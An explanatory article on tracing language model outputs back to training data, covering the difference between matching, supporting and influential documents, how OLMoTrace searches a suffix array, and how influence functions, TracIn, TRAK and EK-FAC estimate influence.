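# Tracing Language Model Outputs to Training Data as a Way for Users to Check Claims

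## What does it mean to trace a model's answer to its training data?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of text called its training corpus. Tracing is any method that links something the model has written to documents in that corpus. A user who doubts an answer might hope to check it by reading those documents, but whether that works depends on how they relate to the answer. A document may share the answer's wording, state what the answer claims, or have helped cause the model to give that answer. Researchers often call all three relations "attribution", although a document can have any one of them without the others.

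### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next at each position in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that does come next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. If enough passages give Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, the model learns to give "Warsaw" a high probability after "Marie Curie was born in".

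A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, usually by several methods in turn. The model learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), to favour the better of two answers (preference optimisation), and to produce answers that earn a reward, for instance when a program confirms the solution to a mathematics problem (reinforcement learning). The methods and their order vary between models. According to the list in *Represented but misread* (2026), the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, and one version of the American model Olmo 3 skipped supervised fine-tuning.

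The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its training data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage, midtraining, added 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a further 50 or 100 billion prepared the models for long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the total.

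After training, a model's parameters contain no list of the documents it learned from. Each passage leaves only small changes to numbers that many other passages also changed, with no record of which passage changed what. The parameters are also far too small to hold all the training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) mention a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. They estimate that text at about 7 terabytes; at four bytes per token, the rate that *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* assumes, it would be 60 terabytes. In experiments with much smaller models, they found that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for the larger model, it can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of its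 training text even on the lower estimate. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, but without a record of where they came from.

So tracing has to go back to the training data. Ai2's tool OLMoTrace searches it for wording that also appears in the answer, while influence functions estimate which training examples made the model more likely to give that answer.

### Match, support and influence

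Suppose a model correctly answers a question with "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". A document is a match if it contains the same or similar wording. It supports the claim if it states the claim or entails it, meaning the claim must be true if the document is. Its influence is how much the answer would change if the developers had left the document out of training or given it less weight.

Influence has a standard formula, which Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, state in terms of the model's loss. The loss on an answer is low when the model gives that answer a high probability; for language models it is normally minus the logarithm of the probability. Then:

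influence of a document = loss without the document − loss with the document

If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.80, and a copy trained without the document gives it 0.60, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51 and the influence is 0.29. A negative influence means the document made the answer less likely. Research on estimating these quantities is called training data attribution (TDA).

Four invented documents show how the relations come apart.

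| Document in the corpus | Match? | Support? | Influence on "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biography: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." | Yes | Yes | Probably positive, perhaps tiny |
| A page on a schoolteacher from Warsaw, Indiana: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and taught here for thirty years." | Yes | No | Probably positive |
| A guide to the Polish capital that never mentions Curie | One word only | No | Possibly positive |
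| A quiz page: "Marie Curie was born in Paris." | In part | No, it contradicts the claim | Probably negative |

The Indiana page contains the exact words of the model's answer, but they refer to a different woman and a different town. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish support, which they call corroborative attribution, from influence, which they call contributive. They count an exact match as one of three common tests of corroboration, along with paraphrase and entailment. But the Indiana page passes the first test and fails the other two, so it seems better to treat matching as a separate relation. The page may still have influenced the answer, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in", whichever Marie Curie the writer meant.

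In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced the factual answers of a model with 8 billion parameters and found many influential passages like the city guide. Some only made a name or a place more probable in general. For a prompt about one man's native language, the top-ranked passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess but doesn't prove that he spoke it.

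The biography may fully support the claim yet have almost no influence on the answer, because a corpus of trillions of tokens contains many other accounts of Curie's life. Removing one hardly changes the probability of "Warsaw". Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the loss from a change in what the answer asserts. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to the content of that answer if the model without it would say "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the model would say "3,475,000 meters", which is the same diameter, however much the loss changed. By that stricter standard, a single biography of Curie would probably not count as contributing.

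### From a found document to a verified claim

A user who wants to verify a claim by tracing needs four things to go right:

1. The tracing method finds the document.
2. The document states the claim or entails it.
3. The source of the document is reliable on this point.
4. The user reads the document correctly.

The Indiana page fails at the second step, but users will notice only if they read past the matching sentence. The quiz page shows why the third step is necessary. If the model had answered "Paris", the quiz page would have matched and supported that answer, which would still have been false. The fourth step is easy to overlook. A biography that places Curie's birth in the Russian Empire is consistent with the model's answer, because Warsaw belonged to that empire in 1867, but it may seem to contradict it.

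Worledge and colleagues reason that a single document can be enough to support a claim if the collection it comes from is up to date, trustworthy and free of contradictions. A well-kept reference library may come close to this, but a training corpus from the web does not. It stops at a certain date, its developers filter it without checking each statement, and it can contain documents that contradict each other, such as the biography and the quiz page. A single document from such a corpus is therefore not enough by itself, and the user has to judge the source each time.

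In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) give much the same advice about their own tool. In their example, a model states that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool shows training documents that contain the same words, and for most pretraining documents the user can also find the address of the original web page. They recommend inspecting both the context and the source. In discussing the tool's limitations, they add that users should not take the retrieved documents as supporting evidence for the output, or as its cause. This is consistent with their advice, because a matching document might support the claim, but someone has to read it to establish that it does.

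### When the cause of an answer matters

Someone who only wants to know where Curie was born needs support for the answer and doesn't need to know what influenced it. That support can come from outside the corpus, such as from an encyclopedia or a search citation, which is a link to a page that the system retrieved when the user asked. Worledge and colleagues point out that supporting documents are also independent of the model, so the same biography can support the same answer from any model. Influence is specific to one model and concerns why that model answered as it did.

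A user may want to trace an answer when it is strange. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) describes a version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, that gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found post-training examples that contained the August date, and Ai2 removed such dates from the post-training data of a larger version. An outside source could have exposed the error but not where it came from. The evidence was a match between the answer and those examples, so their influence on the answer is an inference, though a very plausible one.

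Other purposes require influence from the start. Worledge and colleagues list paying authors whose work shaped an output, deleting a person's data under European privacy law, and finding sources of bias. These are more demanding than verification, since one good supporting document can satisfy a reader, but fair payment requires finding every author who contributed. Worledge and colleagues also argue that developers need both influence and support to repair a faulty model, because the examples that an influence method ranks highest may have nothing to do with the subject of the error.

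Researchers sometimes trace a model's abilities or behaviour, rather than a claim, to its training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026) reports that researchers traced a model's social reasoning to training text rich in dialogue. In September 2026 Ai2 described how the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual post-training examples and tested targeted fixes.

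### Claims that no training document supports

A claim in the output is unsupported if no training document states or entails it, though the claim may still be true.

A model's claim may be false. In a hypothetical example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its collection of novels.

An answer that appears in no training document may still be true, because a model can generalise correctly from what it was trained on. Morris and colleagues note that a model can add two numbers correctly without having met that sum in training. Similarly, if one document gives Curie's year of birth and another gives Einstein's, a model can correctly state which of them was older even if no document compares the two.

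Or the claim may be true by luck. Chang and colleagues asked their model where a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died, and it correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top-ranked passage concerned somebody else, a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Such cases, they suggest, may be guesses from associations between names and nationalities. The same guess would have failed for a namesake who died abroad. (Another passage in the corpus may still state the fact, so the case illustrates luck without proving it.)

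Whether a correct answer reflects generalisation or luck is a matter of degree, and depends on how reliable the underlying pattern is. Inferring that someone born in Amsterdam speaks Dutch is right most of the time, much more often than inferring that someone with an Ethiopian name died in Ethiopia's capital. A user can't tell from the answer alone how reliable the pattern is.

Training data can also support a false answer. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris Games have taken place. They do not call this false answer a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data, and they define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the user's input. More commonly, hallucination means a plausible false statement, whatever the training data contains.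 Their definition is hard to apply because most developers do not publish their training data. For two of their three new tests, they assume that the training data includes Wikipedia. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this assumption as a documented approximation.

### Who has proposed tracing as a help to users

Ai2 released OLMoTrace in April 2025 for researchers, developers and the general public. Its press release lists fact-checking, understanding hallucinations, debugging and auditing among the tool's uses. In an article for Ai2, the lead researcher, Jiacheng Liu, writes that a match adds confidence if the user has personally verified that the documents come from trusted sources. Techzine quoted Liu as promising more, that anyone using the models "can ensure that the data supporting their outputs is trustworthy and verifiable".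 A search for matching words cannot ensure this, and the promise goes beyond what the limitations in Liu's own paper allow.

Librarians took up the idea quickly. *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology Library, recommends the tool for fact-checking and for answering the question "Where did you learn that?" Fact-checking requires text that supports the claim, and answering the question requires text that influenced the model's output. OLMoTrace returns training text that matches the output, which does not by itself show support or influence.

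In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, which grew out of a commission from the Future of Life Foundation, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) write that if AI companies gave the public access to influence methods, users could trace claims to their sources and "double-check" a model. They also discuss royalties for creators and outside audits of training data, neither of which would need public access. They expect most companies to keep such methods for their own use, and think governments are highly unlikely to force them to share. They also doubt that people outside AI research and development want such a tool. Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar view after interviewing ten people in 2023 who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and human resources. They concluded that the key group for training data attribution was developers rather than users. The sample was small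 and came from the researchers' own contacts. A follow-up survey of 31 people included only developers, so it doesn't establish what the public would want.

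## How does a text search of the training data work?

OLMoTrace looks only for exact matches, with the same words in the same order as in the answer. For OLMo 2 32B, the largest model it supported at launch, the corpus holds 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of that for every phrase would take far too long. Ai2 therefore sorts the corpus once, in advance, into an index called a suffix array, which makes finding a phrase much like looking up a word in a dictionary.

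### A suffix array for one sentence

Take a corpus that consists of a single sentence: "Curie was born in Warsaw and Einstein was born in Ulm". A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the text. The longest suffix here is the whole sentence, the next starts at the first "was", and the shortest is just "Ulm". The eleven words give eleven suffixes, which sort alphabetically (ignoring capitals) like this:

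| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and Einstein was born in Ulm |
| 2 | 9 | born in Ulm |
| 3 | 3 | born in Warsaw and Einstein was born in Ulm |
| 4 | 1 | Curie was born in Warsaw and Einstein was born in Ulm |
| 5 | 7 | Einstein was born in Ulm |
| 6 | 10 | in Ulm |
| 7 | 4 | in Warsaw and Einstein was born in Ulm |
| 8 | 11 | Ulm |
| 9 | 5 | Warsaw and Einstein was born in Ulm |
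| 10 | 8 | was born in Ulm |
| 11 | 2 | was born in Warsaw and Einstein was born in Ulm |

The suffix array is only the middle column: 6, 9, 3, 1, 7, 10, 4, 11, 5, 8, 2. The words stay in the original text, and the program reads them there as needed.

Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. To find "born in", the program starts in the middle, at row 6. That row begins with "in Ulm", which comes after "born in" alphabetically, so the program rules out rows 6 to 11. The middle of the remaining five is row 3, which begins with the phrase. Row 2 does too, but rows 1 and 4 do not, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 9 and 3. This method, called binary search, halves the number of rows left with each comparison, so a trillion rows need about 40 comparisons. If a phrase fills millions of rows, the program searches for the first and last of them and subtracts to get the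 count.

### The same index for trillions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine, also called infini-gram, that uses suffix arrays built from some of the largest public text collections. The engine works on tokens instead of words. It stores each token in two bytes and each position in five, so the index takes seven bytes per token. For a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index was about 10 terabytes, and one computer with 128 processors built it in two days. The engine counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. A plain table of every five-token phrase in the same collection would fill 28 terabytes and could not be used to look up longer phrases.

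The index stays on disk during a search, so the engine needs little memory and no graphics processors. Ai2 keeps the OLMoTrace index on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks.

### Why one lookup per starting point is enough

OLMoTrace splits the answer into tokens and looks for unbroken runs of tokens, called spans, that occur word for word in the training corpus. A span may not begin or end partway through a word, and it may contain a full stop or line break only at its end. It must also be maximal, meaning it does not lie inside a longer span that meets the other conditions.

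Suppose the corpus is the single sentence above, and a model writes "Curie was born in Ulm". The model's sentence has two maximal spans, "Curie was born in" and "was born in Ulm". The corpus also contains "born in Ulm", but that span isn't maximal because it is part of a longer match.

An answer of 458 tokens has more than 100,000 possible spans. Liu and colleagues avoid testing them all by doing one lookup per token. Each lookup searches for all the text from that token to the end of the answer. For the first word, that text is "Curie was born in Ulm". No row in the table begins with those words, but the binary search still ends where such a row would belong, between rows 3 and 4. Row 3 begins with "born", so it shares no opening words with the answer. Row 4, "Curie was born in Warsaw", shares four. The longest match starting at "Curie" is therefore "Curie was born in".

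It is enough to compare the answer with the two rows on either side of the gap, because no other row could give a longer match. If a row further down began with the same five words as the answer, every row between it and the gap, including the one right next to the gap, would also begin with those words, because the rows are in alphabetical order. The same is true of the rows above.

The lookups from "was", "born", "in" and "Ulm" each match to the end of the answer. OLMoTrace goes through the results in order and keeps a span only if it ends later than the spans before it, which leaves the two maximal spans. Another lookup finds everywhere a match occurs.

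The lookups are independent and can run at the same time, so disk speed limits how fast the search runs. Ai2 divides the index into 12 parts and searches all of them. Each lookup takes about 40 comparisons in each part, and each comparison takes two disk reads, one for the position and one for the text found there. That makes about 960 reads for every token of the answer. At 80,000 reads per second, a 100-token answer takes about 1.2 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations from Ai2's own use of its models, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

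### From matching spans to a ranked list

Most matching spans are of no interest, because phrases such as "one of the most" occur everywhere. OLMoTrace therefore filters them by span unigram probability. The unigram probability of a token is its share of all tokens in the training data, and the tool multiplies these shares together:

span unigram probability = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

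The tool calculates a span's unigram probability by multiplying together the share of the corpus that each of its tokens makes up. It keeps the spans with the lowest values, which it treats as the most distinctive. Three tokens that each make up one in a hundred of the corpus give a probability of one in a million. Two that each make up one in ten thousand give one in a hundred million, so the shorter span ranks as more distinctive. The tool keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues first kept the longest spans. When they switched to unigram probability, the share of top-ranked documents judged relevant rose from 57.1 to 64.3 per cent.

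For each remaining span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten snippets of training text that contain it. Most spans occur no more than ten times. If a span occurs more often, the tool picks ten snippets at random, so the most reliable source may not be among them.

Next, the tool merges snippets from the same document into one entry in the list, and overlapping spans into one highlight. A merged highlight can mislead users. In an answer as short as the Curie example, only one of the two spans would pass the filter, but in a longer answer both could. The tool would then highlight "Curie was born in Ulm" as one piece, although the claim is false and no document contains it. Liu acknowledges that a highlight may not appear whole in any single document. A user can find this out only by opening the documents. SimpleTrace, the version of the procedure in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*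 (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), avoids this problem by merging two spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus.

Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it has in common with a query. The query here is the user's question together with the model's whole answer. In a widely used form, the score of a document is the sum, over all words in the query, of

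w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × d / a))

where w = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, d is the document's length, and a is the average document length. N is the number of documents, and n is the number that contain the word. The constants k and b are often set to about 1.5 and 0.75. A document's score rises for every query word it contains, and rises more for rare words. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and the same number of repetitions adds less in a long document.

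Suppose OLMoTrace has retrieved 100 documents, of which 5 contain "needle" and 60 contain "built". It measures rarity only among these documents, so the weight w is 2.91 for "needle" and 0.51 for "built". In a document of average length, one use of "needle" adds 2.91 points to the score, and three uses add 1.67 times as many. OLMoTrace scores up to 500 tokens around each match, then labels each document as high, medium or low relevance and colours the highlights accordingly.

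BM25 ignores the order of words. A document that denies a claim can therefore score as high as one that states it.

### The Space Needle example and the authors' warning

In the Space Needle example, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace retrieved ten training documents containing that whole clause. The user can click the highlighted clause to see only those ten documents, and open one to read 500 tokens of context instead of 80.

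Liu and colleagues warn against treating such documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it, and the way the search works supports this warning. None of the five steps uses the model's parameters, so the search would find the same ten documents if a person had typed the sentence about the Space Needle. The steps also don't compare meanings, so a page that quotes the sentence in order to correct it would match just as well. Liu and colleagues say that documents with the same wording are likely to have influenced the output, but they call this a heuristic, and their experiments measure speed and relevance to the topic rather than influence.

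### How relevant the documents are

Liu and colleagues scored documents for relevance from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a text on heart attack symptoms would score 0, a text on cancer in general would score 1, a text on a side effect of breast cancer treatment would score 2, and a text on a symptom specific to breast cancer would score 3. An expert scored the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations. The team then had OpenAI's GPT-4o score the same documents. Its scores mostly agreed with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73), and the team used them to choose better settings.

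| Settings | Scored by | First document | Average of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Early | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Final | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 |

The final scores of 1.82 and 1.50 are therefore a model's judgement. They may also be somewhat too high, because the team chose the settings that raised them. Even with those settings, GPT-4o gave a score of 2 or 3 to only 55.1 per cent of the top five documents, so almost half were not about the right topic. The scale measures only topic, so a document that contradicts the answer could score 3.

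Ai2 later connected the tool to Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes testing it by asking the model for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly stated that he worked at Anthropic, and none of the documents the tool showed him were related to him. One matched the words "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" and described another man. The filter may explain this, because every additional token makes the product smaller, so a long run of ordinary words can look as distinctive as a short run of rare ones.

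Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, got a similar result when they asked OLMo 2 about vicarious trauma, the distress that can come from working with traumatised people. Its answer mentioned "similar symptoms such as anxiety, depression, burnout", and OLMoTrace matched parts of this to texts about nicotine and caffeine, perfectionism, and the mental health of doctors. Ruckdeschel and colleagues then searched the same corpus with their own system and ranked both sets of documents together, and the best document from OLMoTrace came 46th. This illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is, since they tested a single question and used their own system's ranking model.

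### What exact matching misses

A text search dependably finds passages in the training data that have the same wording as the output. Liu and colleagues describe OLMoTrace as open source, but Barmina and colleagues found that Ai2 had released only a layer around the search engine, so they wrote SimpleTrace. The two programs found the same longest matches. In 360 tests with text copied from training documents, SimpleTrace found the exact text every time and the document it came from 357 times. In the other three tests, more than ten documents contained the text, and SimpleTrace retrieved different ones.

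Rewording a statement is enough to prevent a match. A search for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" will not find "Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw", or the same statement in Polish. Ruckdeschel and colleagues point out that misspellings also prevent a match, and that infini-gram treats a word differently if a quotation mark comes directly before it.

A text search also cannot find facts that are spread over several sentences or documents. A biography might begin "Marie Curie was a physicist. She was born in Warsaw." The search could find "was born in Warsaw", but thousands of other biographies would match too, and nothing in the match would connect the city with Curie. A single claim can also be split between two matches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates OLMoTrace with an answer about the singer Celine Dion. One span ends at "Born on March 30, 1968, in", and the next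 begins with "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada". A document may match either span even if it has no information about where she was born.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested whether a search could still find the source of program code after names in it were changed. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some recurring names with random strings, and searched for the originals. The score was 100 if the original always came first and 50 if it always came second. With fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace's method scored 44.3, while a system that combined embedding search with a comparison of many short fragments scored 89.6. Each changed name splits a long match into shorter ones that many other files also contain. With fragments of 7 tokens, which seldom included a changed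 name, OLMoTrace's method did better, scoring 26.1 against 10.5. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and the results may differ for ordinary prose.

### Searching by meaning

One remedy is to let individual words vary. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) does this with a suffix array over 1.4 trillion tokens. For the query "olympics gold medal", the program lists words similar to "olympics" and discards those that do not occur in the corpus. It then extends the rest with words similar to "gold", discards the combinations that do not occur, and does the same for "medal". It can also allow for an added or missing word. In 95 per cent of searches, this takes less than 0.28 seconds. But replacing a word with a similar one can change the claim. The program scores the similarity of "gold medal" and "bronze medals" at about 0.62, and matching the two is useful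 for finding articles about the Olympics but not for checking who won.

Embedding search matches text by meaning more than by wording. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The search turns the query into numbers the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest. It can therefore find a paraphrase that shares almost no words with the answer, or a translation if the network has learned several languages.

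Embedding search is less precise than exact search. "Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Curie was born in Paris" have almost the same words and the same topic, so their embeddings are likely to be close. Yoneda and colleagues describe embedding search as capturing coarse similarity of topic, without regard to word order. There is also always a closest passage, even if the corpus contains nothing on the subject, whereas an exact search for an absent phrase finds nothing. Embedding search also does worse on short queries. In tests by Gurioli and colleagues, embedding search alone scored 5.5 on fragments of 7 tokens, against 20.4 for an older method that compares short strings of characters. With 480 tokens, embedding search scored slightly higher than the older method, 98.8 against 97.8.

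Researchers disagree about whether embedding search can handle a whole training corpus. Yoneda and colleagues list it among the methods that can search a trillion tokens within a second, but Ruckdeschel and colleagues write that conventional search systems do not scale to training corpora. The main obstacle is computing the embeddings, since a neural network would have to process all 4.6 trillion tokens in a corpus like OLMo 2's. Storage is a smaller obstacle. One embedding for each of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would take about 13 terabytes, assuming four bytes per number and the 1,024 numbers per passage that Gurioli and colleagues use, though long documents would need several embeddings each.

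Ruckdeschel and colleagues built InfiniSearch, which keeps the suffix array but also searches by meaning. A language model suggests related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma". Infini-gram then finds documents that contain combinations of these terms, and only those documents go through an embedding model and a second model that ranks them. In a test on 301 queries, adding the related terms raised the share of relevant documents that the search could reach from 69.6 to 85.0 per cent. But on a collection of 33 billion tokens, far smaller than OLMo 2's corpus, the first stage alone typically took 33 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for an ordinary BM25 search.

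In the vicarious trauma example, Ruckdeschel and colleagues report that the top-ranked document generally supported the claim. But for the claim that burnout can be a symptom of vicarious trauma, the passage they show from that document describes how "compassion satisfaction" can lessen the effects of burnout. The passage is on the right topic but does not say that vicarious trauma causes burnout.

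## How is the influence of a training example estimated?

The direct way to measure a document's influence on an answer is leave-one-out retraining, which means training a second model on all the data except that document and comparing the two models' losses on the answer. Searching the training text alone cannot measure influence, because influence depends on the model.

To find the most influential document this way, developers would have to train a new model for every document in the corpus. Chang and colleagues trained their model on 365 million passages, so they would have needed 365 million more training runs. Leaving out many examples at once requires fewer runs. A method called datamodels trains models on random subsets of the data, then fits a score to each example so that the scores in a subset add up to the output of the model trained on that subset. But this may take tens or hundreds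 of thousands of models, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). For a large language model, researchers therefore estimate influence from a single model they have already trained.

### From a small change in weight to a change in loss

Most of these estimates build on the influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They estimate the effect of removing an example by calculating what would happen if it counted slightly less in training, then scaling the result up to full removal.

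The calculation uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian is a table with a row and a column for each parameter. It shows how fast each number in the gradient changes as each parameter changes, and so how sharply the loss curves. The same push moves the parameters much farther in a nearly flat valley of the loss than in a steep-sided one.

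Let n be the number of training examples, H the Hessian of the average training loss, and g the gradient of the loss on one training example. The query is the answer to be traced together with its question, and q is the gradient of the loss on the query.

1. Training ends where the average loss is lowest. Its gradient there is zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters would lower the loss further.
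2. Give the example a small extra weight ε. At the old parameters, the gradient is now εg instead of zero.
3. The parameters shift by some amount d until the gradient is zero again. A shift of d changes the gradient by about Hd, so Hd + εg = 0 and d = −εH⁻¹g. With a single parameter, multiplying by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ just means dividing by the curvature.
4. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. The shift is then H⁻¹g/n.
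5. To get the change in the query's loss, multiply each number in q by the matching number in the shift and add up the products. This sum is called a dot product.

The result is

influence ≈ (1/n) × q · H⁻¹g

As before, a positive value means the example made the answer more likely. The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so programs that only rank examples leave it out.

Koh and Liang use a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the Hessian matters. When they leave it out, every training image of a 7 seems to help the model recognise a given test image of a 7. Including it shows that some of those training images hurt, because the model treats them as very different from the test image.

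### A worked example with three numbers

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, which estimates a single number from the training examples 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on each example is half the squared difference between the estimate and the example, the average loss is lowest at the mean, 3. The gradient for an example is the estimate minus the example, so for 6 it is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. According to the formula, removing 6 shifts the estimate by −3/3 = −1, from 3 to 2, but retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

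Suppose the query is the number 7. Its loss is 8 when the estimate is 3, and its gradient is −4.

| Example removed | Estimate: formula | Estimate: retraining | Change in loss on 7: formula | Change in loss on 7: retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.50 | +4.00 | +7.13 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.50 | −1.33 | −1.88 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.00 | −2.67 | −3.50 |

The formula ranks the examples correctly and gets every sign right, but it underestimates every change for two reasons. First, it uses the curvature of all three examples, although removing 6 also removes a third of the curvature. Koh and Liang drop the term for this reduction in the last step of their derivation. Keeping it gives a curvature of 2/3 and a shift of −1.5, which is exactly right. Second, the formula approximates the query's loss with a straight line, although the loss is curved.

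Both errors shrink as the number of examples grows. For a mean, the predicted shift is (n − 1)/n of the true one, which is two thirds with three examples and 99.9999 per cent with a million. In a corpus of hundreds of millions of passages, this approximation therefore matters much less than the amount of computation required and the assumptions behind the calculation.

### Gradient similarity: TracIn

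For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries. A single gradient would take up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the formula requires a separate gradient for every training passage.

TracIn, the method of Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, needs no Hessian. It follows the query's loss through training and credits each example with the drop in loss at the steps that use it. Added together, these credits equal the whole drop in the query's loss. Each step moves the parameters against the example's gradient g, by an amount that depends on the step size, so the query's loss falls by about

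step size × q · g

The product is positive when the example and the query would move the parameters in similar directions. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores "proponents" and those with negative scores "opponents".

Replaying every step would be impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues add up the dot products at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, points out that the ideal version also assumes training on one example at a time, which would be far too slow. Real training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, so Pruthi and colleagues divide the credit within each batch according to the dot products. In a test on a small classifier of handwritten digits, the estimated drop in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual drop.

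Influence estimates depend on which checkpoint is used. In the same classifier, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the full calculation than those from the last checkpoint, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. Yet methods for large language models often use only the final parameters. Chang and colleagues suspect that these methods therefore sometimes miss the passages from which a model learned common facts early in training. When they traced their model's correct answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, the top-ranked passage was a credit for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

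### Random projection: TRAK

TRAK uses random projection to make gradients small enough to store. It replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of all the numbers in the gradient. It uses the same weights for every example. A single sum is a poor measure of whether two gradients are similar, but over thousands of sums the random errors largely cancel, so the dot product of two short lists is close to that of the full gradients.

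TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, first approximates the network by a function that is linear in its parameters. This turns the problem into logistic regression, a simple statistical model that already has a good leave-one-out formula. The gradients are the model's inputs, and a small table calculated from the projected gradients replaces the Hessian. TRAK then averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets the smallest scores to zero.

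To test TRAK, Park and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset and checked whether the sum of the scores in each half predicted the ranking of the models' outputs. TRAK did about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. These tests used image classifiers and a language model, all far smaller than today's assistants. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives a proof, under simplifying assumptions, that TRAK may fail to separate influential examples from unrelated ones if the projection makes the lists too short.

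### A compact Hessian: EK-FAC

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the full formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using a compact approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers of the network, so each layer has its own, smaller Hessian. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian is still a table with a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds this table from two tables of 1,000 by 1,000. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Each entry of the large table is the product of one entry from each small table, a construction called a Kronecker product. The small tables have two million entries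 in total, and inverting them is enough to invert the large one.

The product would be accurate if the inputs and the output gradients were statistically independent, but they generally are not. EK-FAC partly corrects for this by measuring the actual size of the gradients along each of the million directions the small tables define. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, it was about as accurate as the usual iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. For simplicity, they included only the parameters in one type of layer, though these make up most of the model.

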